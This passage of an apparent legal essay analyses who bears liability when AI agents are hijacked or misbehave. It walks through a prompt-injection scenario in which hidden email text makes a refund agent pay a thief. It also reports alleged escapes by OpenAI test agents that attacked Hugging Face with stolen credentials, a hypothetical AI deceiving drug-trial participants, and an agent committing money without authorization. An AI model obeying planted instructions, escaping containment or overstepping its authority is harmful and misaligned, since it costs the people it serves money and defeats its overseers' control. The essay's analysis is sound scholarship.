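Suppose the management company in the door-code case also uses its agent to refund security deposits. A tenant has moved out, and the company owes her $3,000. The theft happens in five steps:

1. A stranger emails the company a message with hidden text that asks for the refund to go to his bank account.
2. The agent reads the email along with its standing instructions and the tenant's file.
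3. The model treats the hidden text as an instruction and prepares a payment order.
4. The company's software sends the order to its bank, using the company's genuine credentials.
5. The bank pays, and the stranger withdraws the money and disappears.

The developer might have prevented the third step with better training or a filter. The company could have kept outside emails away from the part of the system that makes payments, or had an employee call the tenant before accepting new bank details.

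**The tenant's** best claim is against the company for breach of contract. The lease requires the company to return her deposit, and paying a thief does not satisfy that obligation. She doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless. The company's best defense would be that she helped cause the mistake, for example by letting the thief take over her email account. She didn't help cause it on these facts, so she should win.

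The company will then try to pass the loss on to the developer. Its best claim is that the developer broke a specific promise about the agent's security or concealed a known weakness. The developer's best defense is usually the contract. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that software companies generally offer their products "as-is" and disclaim liability in their terms of service. American courts often enforce such terms between businesses, though many will not let a company use them to escape liability for fraud. The developer would also point to any warning it gave about letting the agent make payments without human approval.

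The company could argue that the bank ignored an agreed security check. If the bank followed a reasonable procedure and received an order with genuine credentials, it will probably not have to refund the money.

Everyone who lost money has a strong claim against the stranger for fraud or theft, but nobody can find him.

If the management company is bankrupt, the tenant may have to sue the developer in negligence. She could argue that it knew its customers would connect the model to bank accounts, yet released a model that was too easy to fool. The developer would reply that she has lost only money, and that negligence law often does not compensate purely financial loss.

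### The economic loss rule

The developer would rely on the economic loss rule, under which courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims over purely financial losses. The rule often defeats a claim even if the defendant was plainly careless and the loss was easy to foresee.

One reason for the rule is that financial losses can spread almost without end. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak from a gas storage facility drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. Local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company, but California's highest court rejected their negligence claims for purely financial losses. If every shop could recover its lost sales, its suppliers might be able to recover theirs too, and judges would have trouble deciding where to stop.

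Courts have a separate reason to limit negligence claims when the parties have a contract. A business that buys an AI agent can negotiate over who will pay if the agent fails, accept weaker protection for a lower price, or buy insurance. Courts are therefore reluctant to let it use negligence law to get protection that the contract doesn't provide.

The first reason is weak when applied to the tenant's deposit. The theft took a fixed sum from one person, and compensating her would not lead to claims from every business where she might have spent it. The second reason does not fit her dispute with the developer, because the two never had a chance to bargain. But the rule has no general exception for cases where its reasons are weak, so she would have to fit her claim within an established one.

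Courts reached different results in the closest precedents, which concern stolen payment-card data. In *Sovereign Bank v. BJ's Wholesale Club* (2008), a bank reimbursed its customers for fraudulent purchases made with card data stolen from a retailer, then sued the retailer for negligence. A federal appeals court rejected the claim under Pennsylvania's economic loss rule. In *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland Payment Systems* (2013), another federal appeals court let similar banks sue a card processor under New Jersey law. The court reasoned that the processor knew which banks would lose money if thieves got the data, so its liability would not be boundless, and that the banks might otherwise have had no remedy.

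The tenant is in a similar position to the banks in *Heartland* if the developer knew the agent would handle tenants' deposits. Pennsylvania law may also have become more favorable to the tenant since *Sovereign*, because the state's highest court later let the hospital employees in *Dittman* recover purely financial losses.

Other exceptions depend on a special relationship or on false information. California courts sometimes allow a claim if the defendant's work was meant to benefit the plaintiff, as when a notary's mistake costs an intended heir an inheritance. Many states also recognize negligent misrepresentation, which covers people who reasonably rely on false information that a business carelessly supplied to guide them.

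A victim with no connection to either company would have more trouble recovering its losses. If the hidden text made the agent send a false invoice to a bakery that had never dealt with the management company, and the bakery paid by mistake, the bakery would have no contract to enforce. It could allege negligent misrepresentation, but the company would argue that a careful bakery would not have paid for services it never ordered.

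Ramakrishnan's proposed duty to prevent agents from doing what would be an intentional tort if a person did it might not help the bakery. Fraud requires the speaker to know that a statement is false or not care whether it is true, so a court that compared the agent to an honest clerk deceived by the stranger would find that the agent had not committed fraud. Taking another person's property can be a tort even if the taker believes it is allowed, so the proposal would work better for an agent that emptied the bakery's account directly. To protect the bakery in both situations, a court would need to define the duty by what the manipulator did through the agent.

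### Fraud on human employees

Thieves tricked employees into paying false invoices long before AI agents existed. In these cases, courts often must decide which of two innocent businesses bears the loss.

In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), a dealer agreed to buy 12 trucks for $570,000. Thieves who had gained access to the email correspondence sent the buyer false wiring instructions, and the buyer sent them the money. A federal trial court in Florida found that neither side had been careless with its email, but placed the loss on the buyer because it was in the better position to detect the fraud. The false instructions named a different bank and recipient from the parties' earlier dealings, and a telephone call to the seller would probably have exposed the fraud.

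*Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018) concerned a sale of 20 Ford Explorers for about $736,000. A hacker got into the email account of the seller's manager and used it to tell the buyer to wire the money to an out-of-state account. The buyer paid the hacker and collected the cars. The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again, but the Sixth Circuit reversed and sent the case back for trial. The trial court was to consider whether either dealer's lack of ordinary care had contributed to the fraud, and could divide the loss if both were at fault. Both courts drew on rules about checks obtained by impersonating the person entitled to payment.

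These decisions would apply quite directly to a dispute between a deployer and the people it does business with. Suppose the hijacked agent sends a current tenant new bank details for her rent, and she pays the thief. A court following *Beau Townsend* would ask whether the company had carelessly let a stranger control its messages and whether she should have checked the new details. She has a good argument, because the message came from the company's own agent through its usual channel. But if the message named an unfamiliar recipient and demanded payment weeks early, *Arrow* would support the company.

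The truck cases are less useful against the developer. The dealers' contracts did not settle who would pay for a hacker's fraud, so the courts needed a rule to decide it. A developer's contract with a deployer often includes detailed limits on liability, and a court will normally start with those. The bakery can't rely on the truck cases at all, because they were contract disputes in which one side had to bear the loss and the court had to decide which. In a negligence suit, the developer may owe the bakery nothing, even if it could have prevented the fraud more cheaply than anyone else.

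Comparing an agent with a deceived employee also has limits. A careful bookkeeper might pay a skillfully forged invoice, but she would be foolish to obey a sentence in it telling her to ignore her manager. An AI agent may obey that sentence even if it does the rest of the job well. A deployer's experience supervising people is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do, so the developer's warnings matter more.

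A thief must usually deceive employees one at a time, but if a planted instruction works on a widely used model, he can try it against every business that has deployed the model. This is a good reason to hold the developer responsible for weaknesses in the model, though each deployer still decides how much money is at risk.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

Several scholars would begin with the same question as the truck cases. Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that the developer is generally the "least cost avoider," the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost, because it controls training and safeguards, can spread the cost of precautions across all its customers, and can detect defects that others have trouble finding. Anat Lior similarly told Axios that frontier labs are often in the best position to bear primary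 responsibility, but companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm.

Herbosch would also hold users responsible for risks they understand, as when a doctor relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate. The same reasoning suggests that the management company should bear the loss if the developer had clearly warned it to require approval for payments. A small landlord who bought a ready-made agent with unsafe default permissions has a better case against the seller.

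Prompt injection shows why a court should not look for a single cheapest precaution. Only the developer can make the model harder to fool for everyone who uses it. But a telephone call before a refund goes to a new account costs the deployer very little, and it works even if the model's training fails. (How much each company must spend on precautions is a separate question about the standard of care.)

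Herbosch also suggests treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for the resulting errors. This approach would probably not cover most prompt injection. The vulnerability comes mainly from how a model processes text, and every copy has it, so it is closer to a design defect.

### Treating the agent like an employee

Agency law concerns people who act on behalf of others. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) use it to identify three possible claims against a company that delegates work to an AI agent. Negligent selection would apply if the company chose an unsuitable agent for the task. Negligent supervision would apply if it failed to monitor the agent properly. Vicarious liability would make the company responsible for what the agent did within the scope of its work.

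The first two are the most useful because they concern the company's own carelessness and do not require a court to treat software as a person. The tenant could say that the management company never tested the agent against hidden instructions, or ignored an alert that the agent was sending a refund to an unfamiliar account. In practice, these would be ordinary negligence claims, and the economic loss rule could still defeat them.

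Vicarious liability is a worse fit because an AI system cannot commit a tort. If a court treated the agent like an employee anyway, the hijacking would not necessarily take the agent outside the scope of its work. A clerk who sends a refund to an impostor still believes she is doing her job, so her employer can be liable for her carelessness even though only the thief benefited.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) draws on a criminal law doctrine that fits prompt injection well. A person who uses an innocent agent, such as a child or a deceived messenger, to commit a crime is as guilty as if he had committed it himself. Under this doctrine, an outsider who hijacks an AI agent is responsible for what it does, but that doesn't help a victim who can't find the outsider.

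More broadly, they propose that courts use an AI system's behavior as evidence of human fault. A court would examine the goals the system pursued, its ability to predict consequences, and its safety features, then trace these back to the people who built, modified, deployed and used it. In the deposit case, the safety features would matter most. If the agent could change a payee and send the money without any check, that would be evidence against whoever designed or approved that arrangement.

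### The interaction-based framework

Yao would have courts examine the record of what the human and the agent did, and find the point at which the agent departed from its assigned task. The framework has three categories:

- **Pure tool use**, in which a person controls each step. Ordinary product liability rules apply.
- **Collaborative planning**, in which a person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, or a person carries out the agent's advice. For the first kind, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. The person who set the goal is not automatically liable for methods chosen by the agent, and the developer or deployer may be liable for giving it too much freedom.
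- **Autonomous drift**, in which the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Yao would release the user from responsibility and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. Yao classifies this as collaborative planning because the sponsorship was an unauthorized way of pursuing the man's own goal.

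None of Yao's four examples involves an outsider who planted instructions, and that situation does not fit clearly into one of the categories. The hijacked agent pursued a thief's goal that the management company had never approved, which looks like autonomous drift. But the agent's assigned task was to refund the deposit, and changing the bank account could look like a mistaken way of doing that. The first description would make the developer strictly liable, while the second would allow the company to be blamed for the permissions it granted. A sensible rule should not make liability depend so much on how a lawyer describes the payment.

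Yao's proposed standard of care is more helpful. An agent would have to describe any high-risk action, such as a major payment or an irreversible step, and get a person's approval before taking it. A vague setting that allowed the agent to work autonomously would not always be enough. Companies would also have to keep tamper-evident records, and a court could draw conclusions against a company that didn't. In a prompt injection case, those records might contain the planted text, the agent's response and any warning that someone ignored. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to clicking "yes" without reading.

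### Could contracts solve the problem?

Hyperdimensional's essay proposes relying more on contracts. AI systems could negotiate terms for each business use, with the developer accepting more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. The contracts could include compensation for people outside the contract, and taking part would shield developers from tort claims.

This could work well between a developer and a deployer, who can set a price for the risk. One reader objected that the harder question is what a careless developer owes an injured person with whom it has no contract. The objection is serious because the bakery would have no say in the terms, and the two companies could agree on a low price for risks that fall on somebody else. The proposal would protect the bakery only if the law required adequate compensation for outsiders in exchange for the shield.

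### When no outsider steered the agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any outsider directing them. OpenAI was testing the agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports the company's account that the agents escaped, used stolen credentials and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers.

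California sued OpenAI on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. The complaint states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

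In most misuse cases, the company can argue that somebody else's crime was a superseding cause. OpenAI can't easily make that argument here, because no outside criminal was involved and the agents are not legal persons whose choices could count as a superseding cause. If the allegations are true, OpenAI itself ran a dangerous test and failed to contain it, rather than merely giving a criminal an opportunity, so a negligence claim would not depend on the disputed theory of negligent enabling.

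But California sued under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, not for negligence. Public nuisance covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the conduct. California doesn't have to show that the attack injured a particular person or damaged a particular computer, so the economic loss rule is much less of an obstacle. The suit is mainly a way to prevent future attacks and might not compensate Hugging Face.

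Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. If the company did sue, OpenAI could argue that it took reasonable precautions, that it could not have foreseen the agents' actions, or that others shared responsibility. It could also argue that the cost of investigating a break-in is a purely financial loss. Hugging Face would answer that the agents had interfered with its computers, and a court would have to decide whether that counted as damage to property.

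The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This reply could help OpenAI if the company shows that it took the same precautions as other careful labs. But it could hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because the company can hardly claim surprise at a danger that it and all its competitors already knew about.

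## How much care is enough, and should careful developers pay too?

A company that owed the victim a duty still wins a negligence suit if it took reasonable care. An AI company can therefore admit that criminals sometimes get past its safeguards and argue that it did enough. A jury must then decide how much care is enough for a technology that nobody knows how to make completely safe. Some scholars would avoid that question by making developers legally required to pay for certain harms, however careful they were.

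### The Hand formula

In January 1944, a barge broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The employee in charge of the barge had been ashore since the previous day. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand assessed whether leaving the barge unattended was careless by comparing the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so it is more useful to compare a precaution's burden with the expected loss it avoids.

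Suppose a company runs AI agents that issue door codes for hundreds of apartment buildings. Having employees approve each code would cost $2 million a year. It would also reduce the yearly chance that attackers exploit the agents on a large scale, causing $150 million in losses, from 3 percent to 1 percent. The expected yearly loss would fall from $4.5 million to $1.5 million. Omitting the approval step is unreasonable because it would save $3 million a year and cost only $2 million.

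Small changes to the figures reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Yearly cost | Expected loss avoided | Is omission reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $3 million | No |
| Approvals need twice as many staff | $4 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Approval only cuts the chance to 2 percent | $2 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| The possible loss is $90 million | $2 million | $1.8 million | Yes |
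| A filter has already cut the chance to 1.5 percent | $2 million | $0.75 million | Yes |

The plaintiff can also propose a cheaper precaution. Suppose that requiring approval only for unusual requests cost $400,000 and cut the chance of harm from 3 percent to 1.2 percent. That would reduce the expected harm by $2.7 million. Requiring approval for every request would cost another $1.6 million but reduce the expected harm by only another $300,000. A careful company could therefore stop at the cheaper precaution, but it could not justify doing nothing.

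The burden of a precaution includes the trouble it causes honest users, such as a nurse who waits in the lobby while someone approves her code. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, makes a similar point about software that detects tumors in medical scans. A missed tumor usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the developer should work harder to avoid missed tumors, but too many false alarms make the software useless. He adds that each further improvement in accuracy tends to cost more than the last, so at some point a reasonable developer can stop improving it.

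Jurors rarely see figures this tidy. Under California's standard instruction, they just consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation. Nobody has reliable figures for how often a new kind of attack will succeed. Lawyers can still use the formula to organize their arguments. A plaintiff who can name a cheap step that would probably have worked is in a much better position than one who can only say that the model was dangerous.

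### What other companies do

A developer will often defend itself by showing that it did what its competitors do. The leading case on that defense is another of Hand's decisions, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs towing coal barges lost two of the barges in a gale off New Jersey. With working radio receivers, the crews could have heard the storm warnings and taken shelter. Hardly any tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Hand held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

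Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. It counts for more when many independent businesses have reached the same practice through experience. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and they are racing each other, so a practice they share may result from competitive pressure as much as from their judgment about safety.

Custom can also help the plaintiff. If one developer has adopted a safeguard, its competitors will struggle to argue that the safeguard was impossible or unaffordable. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further after a catastrophe. If a developer had omitted a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, and the precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe, the developer would owe extra damages or penalties and its directors could be personally liable.

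In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil expects custom to protect developers in practice. He predicts that if OpenAI did all the standard testing before releasing a model, it would probably not be liable to the victims of a scammer who jailbroke it, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The victims could cite *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that following custom isn't always enough, but they would have to identify a precaution OpenAI should have taken, like the radios the tugs lacked in that case. If every known safeguard fails against a determined scammer, there may be no such precaution.

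### What a company's own policy proves

The large developers publish policies that describe the tests they will run and the safeguards they will apply before releasing a dangerous model. A plaintiff who discovers that a developer skipped a promised test will want to tell the jury that the developer broke its own rules.

Courts usually let jurors hear evidence of a company's own safety rules but do not treat those rules as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who slipped on a puddle at an Indiana store relied on the company's safety manual. The trial judge told jurors they could treat the manual's rules as evidence of what the company recognized as ordinary care. Indiana's highest court ordered a new trial because a company may choose rules stricter than the law requires. Treating every broken rule as proof of negligence would also lead companies to write weaker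 rules.

A policy is still good evidence that the company knew about a danger and thought a precaution was practical. The dispute over breach in *Raine v. OpenAI* shows how this might work. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch before Google, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. If the allegation about testing is true, OpenAI's original schedule would help the parents, because its own staff had thought the longer testing worthwhile.

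### How well safeguards resist attack

Recent tests suggest that safeguards have improved a great deal and that persistent attackers can still get through some of them.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. The experts needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model this way, but more than seven hours for another released six months later.

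Anthropic published a test of a new filtering system in January 2026. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. No attack got answers to all eight as detailed as those from an unprotected model. The filters refused about one in 2,000 requests from ordinary users, which suggests that strong protection against a narrow set of dangers doesn't have to inconvenience many people.

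The results for prompt injection were more mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic reported tests of its Claude Opus 4.6 model against attackers that could adapt and try again. Every attack failed when the model was writing code, but when it was operating a computer through its screen, attackers who had 200 tries succeeded in 57 percent of the test scenarios, even with extra safeguards on. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are out of date.

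Companies chose and ran some of these tests themselves, and a test measures only the attacks that the testers thought of. But the results are specific enough to matter in court. A developer whose model's safeguards failed against a one-line story about a crime novel would have trouble claiming that nothing better was available in 2026, while one whose filters failed only after weeks of expert effort would have a good defense.

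### Reasonable care when every defense can fail

If any model can be fooled, a careful company should plan for what happens next. The number of attempts is one thing it can control. Suppose each try at a jailbreak has a 2 percent chance of success, and the tries are independent. An attacker with 200 tries will succeed about 98 percent of the time. If the company suspends the account after five suspicious tries, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The model is no harder to fool, but monitoring has made the attack much less likely to work. (An attacker with many accounts would do better, which is one reason to check who users are.)

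Herbosch would also have deployers limit the damage by keeping a human in the loop where a mistake could cause serious financial or physical harm. He would have developers keep accurate records of how an agent performs and warn deployers not to rely on it uncritically. In the door-code case, the management company could let the agent answer questions about parking but not issue a code to anyone a tenant hasn't named.

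A developer can also make a model's most dangerous abilities harder to reach. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer queries on some sensitive topics. This burdens honest users less than a refusal does, so it is easier to justify under the Hand formula.

A developer can't take any of these steps after it publishes a model's weights. It has to take care before the release, by testing what the model can do once someone removes its refusals and by deciding whether to publish at all.

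### Can the decision to release be careless?

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) doubts that courts will examine a developer's decision to build a particular AI system in the first place. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. He expects courts to ask similarly narrow questions about AI, such as whether the developer used well-established safety techniques.

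Ramakrishnan disagrees. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid made the same point about cricket in the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), saying that people shouldn't play on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Courts excuse unnecessary car trips because nearly everyone accepts the risks of ordinary driving, but people haven't accepted the release of dangerous AI models in the same way. He also found no case in which a developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, as the developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

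He is right that negligence law can apply to a decision to release. But *Lance* concerned a drug that nobody should take, while most users of a general-purpose model find it useful and do no harm with it. Victims of misuse will rarely be able to show that a model was too dangerous for anyone to use. They will more often have to argue that the developer should have released it differently, for example by keeping the weights private or restricting one dangerous ability.

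### How specifically must the company foresee the harm?

The probability of harm (P) in the Hand formula depends on how one describes the accident. A stranger was very unlikely to use white text in an email about parking to get a code for one particular apartment and then beat the tenant. Someone was much more likely to eventually trick the agent into letting an intruder into some building. The second description is the right one for judging the precaution, because requiring an employee's approval would guard against all such tricks.

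The same choice arises when a court uses foreseeability to decide duty or scope of liability. A defendant will describe the events in detail to make them look like a freak accident, and a plaintiff will describe them in general terms. Scholars who write about AI mostly favor general descriptions, but they apply them at different stages of the case.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, concentrates on duty. The proposal covers personal injuries caused by AI agents that work with little or no human oversight. It has three parts:

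- States whose law on foreseeability already favors plaintiffs should leave it alone.
- States that examine the detailed facts when deciding duty should use broad categories instead. A court would accept, for example, that an autonomous agent may foreseeably injure someone through misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend), malfunction or misuse.
- Courts should keep looking at the detailed facts when they decide breach and proximate cause, so that developers don't become liable for every strange accident.

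Abungu justifies this by arguing that developers are responsible for much of the unpredictability, because they choose designs that perform well over designs that people can understand, and then let agents act without supervision. If a developer's own design choices made the harm hard to predict, that difficulty should not excuse it from liability.

Weil would apply a broad test at the later stage of proximate cause. In an earlier paper that Abungu summarizes, he proposes holding a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific injury. Herbosch thinks existing law can already handle the problem. Nobody can predict each output of today's systems, he writes, but the type of output is generally foreseeable. For example, a company knows that a fooled agent will issue codes to the wrong people, even if it doesn't know which email will fool the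 agent.

Abungu's argument about design choices fits malfunctions better than misuse. The poisoner's crime was hard to predict mainly because he hid his intentions, and a more understandable model would not have revealed them. Treating misuse as one broad category is still easy to defend, because developers who test for misuse and publish policies about it can hardly call it unforeseeable. But the proposal would not help victims everywhere. New York's highest court ruled for the gun makers in *Hamilton* partly because foreseeability, however broad, does not create a duty by itself.

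### The case for strict liability

If negligence law does not hold careful developers liable, the victims of an unavoidable jailbreak bear the loss. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that this gives developers the wrong incentives. A developer keeps the profits from a powerful model while strangers bear part of the risk, which economists call a negative externality. He would make developers strictly liable, even when they take care, as the law already does with people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

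Weil prefers strict liability to negligence for two main reasons. First, negligence gives a developer little reason to do more than follow established safety practices, which may not be good enough in AI. Under strict liability, the developer saves money whenever it finds a new way to prevent harm. Second, strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. In a related argument, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, published by Tech Policy Press, compares advanced AI to nuclear waste, which remains dangerous however carefully people handle it.

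Victims of misuse have another reason to want such a rule. Weil notes that strangers, unlike customers, can't punish an unsafe company by taking their business elsewhere. The dental clinic in the worm case wasn't the developer's customer, so it had no way to demand a safer model.

Opponents include *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), which rejects applying strict liability to AI across the board. The most detailed objections come from Ramakrishnan.

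### The coding tutor

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay. The same would be true in his email example, where someone uses a model to spread malicious software faster. In both cases the model did something useful, and the criminal used it as anyone else might.

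His objection is that developers would pay for all the harm such abilities cause while receiving only part of the benefit. Suppose the tutor is worth $10 million a year to society, the developer earns $2 million of that, and students who turn to crime cause $3 million in losses. Society is $7 million better off with the tutor, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1 million and would withdraw it or make it worse at teaching. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable precautions could keep offering it.

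Weil replies that strict liability would discourage a product only when its risks exceeded its expected benefits. That is true if the developer can collect those benefits from its customers, but the tutor's developer can't. The problem is more serious for general-purpose models than for narrow ones, because people use general-purpose models in so many ways that the developer can't foresee every misuse or easily insure against them all.

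Strict liability could also affect which questions models answer. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicines would have a reason to make its model refuse ordinary questions about safe doses.

### Would subsidies solve the problem?

Weil would deal with outside benefits separately, by giving developers grants, tax credits or prizes. The economist Steven Shavell argues more generally that activities with outside benefits should face strict liability combined with subsidies, rather than negligence. On this view, excusing developers from paying for harm is a badly aimed subsidy, because it rewards dangerous models along with useful ones.

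Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change decisions about particular features. If the government gave the tutor's developer $5 million a year for building AI, the developer could still save $1 million by withdrawing the tutor. Only a payment tied to the tutor would persuade the developer to keep offering it. To design such payments for a technology with thousands of uses, the government would need to know which abilities were worth more to society than to their developers, and in what circumstances. He doubts that any legislature will create such a program soon.

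Ramakrishnan has the better argument here, at least for everyday abilities such as teaching and writing email. Weil's position is stronger for abilities that are mostly useful to a few paying customers and could do enormous damage if misused, because a developer can charge those customers for the risk.

### Strict liability for the most dangerous abilities

A narrower rule would make developers strictly liable only for abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new germs, so it would not cover the coding tutor.

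Courts would have trouble adopting this rule on their own. They rarely hold makers strictly liable for what others do with a dangerous object. Also, under the Third Restatement, an activity in common use can't be abnormally dangerous, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to become common as more developers acquire them.

He also thinks the line would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous. It is less clear how to classify a model that finds weaknesses in complicated software, or one that finds them only in simple software. The three differ in how much harm each is likely to do, and negligence law already considers that directly. The ability to find weaknesses also helps the people who repair them. Once many models can do it, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers, and strict liability would ignore that benefit.

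The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes model legislation that would make strict liability depend on the size of the harm. Developers of the largest AI models would be strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers and users would be exempt from this new liability. For five years, a developer that published a model's weights would be responsible only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or modified versions of it.

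These thresholds avoid arguments about which abilities are dangerous, but they would exclude most victims of misuse. The harm in the poisoning and door-code cases would fall far below them. Because the bill adds up losses over a year, the clinic in the worm case could benefit, but only if the worm's total damage was large enough. The clinic would also have to show that the catastrophe was foreseeable, which is part of the inquiry that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

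### Harms too large to pay for

Some possible harms would bankrupt any developer. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A company that can lose no more than it owns has little financial reason to care whether a catastrophe would cost ten or a hundred times its assets.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes this problem worse. Under negligence, a developer that takes extra precautions may persuade a jury that it was careful and so survive. Under strict liability, it goes bankrupt either way. He gives an example in which a company with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and chooses among three safety programs:

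| Program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $5 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the company would choose the basic program, which would cost it $60 million including its expected loss, compared with $75 million for the advanced program and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Society would be much better off with the comprehensive program.

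Negligence improves these incentives less than Ramakrishnan suggests. Under the Hand formula, reasonable care requires the comprehensive program, because the last $150 million spent on it avoids $800 million in expected losses. But the comprehensive program costs $200 million, so the company would still prefer the basic program even if the comprehensive one guaranteed it would escape liability. It would choose the advanced program only if it thought a jury was more than 60 percent likely to accept that program as reasonable. Negligence would therefore help in this example only if the company expected juries to be more lenient than the formula.

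Weil's solution is punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, where an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages would total $10 million. If the jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

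Weil acknowledges serious obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are wary of awards many times larger than the victim's loss. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional, and the award in his example is 200 times the compensation. The award also depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If that chance was really 0.02 percent, each participant should receive $2 million instead of $20 million, and experts could easily disagree by that much.

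The plan also depends on near misses being common. Weil estimates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only 10, punitive damages would probably not deter the worst risks, and Weil accepts that regulators might then need to approve models before release, as they do with new drugs. He would also require developers of potentially dangerous models to carry liability insurance, because an insurer may be more cautious than a developer that underestimates the risk.

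### Companies that would rather not know

Testing a model can produce evidence against its developer. A report that the model helps beginners write malicious software could help the clinic prove what caused its loss and support punitive damages by showing the developer knew of the danger. A company thinking only about lawsuits might prefer not to run the test.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would help only a little with this, even though plaintiffs would no longer need evidence of carelessness. Juries would still award more against a company that knew about a danger, and evidence that a particular model caused the harm would become even more valuable to plaintiffs. Developers would therefore be more tempted to publish the weights, which would leave them with no records of use. Negligence law could offset that temptation, since choosing the riskier form of release without a good reason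 could itself be a breach, but strict liability would not.

He concludes that no liability rule can solve the problem alone. Legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms, or that don't hire independent evaluators. But he thinks regulators or outside experts also need the power to check for dangers before anyone is hurt.

### The malfunction rule

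Negligence is expensive to prove. The developer holds the records, and many of the experts who could explain them used to work for the large AI companies and may still own shares in them. The victim must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody fully understands why a model behaves as it does. Weil treats this as another reason for strict liability.

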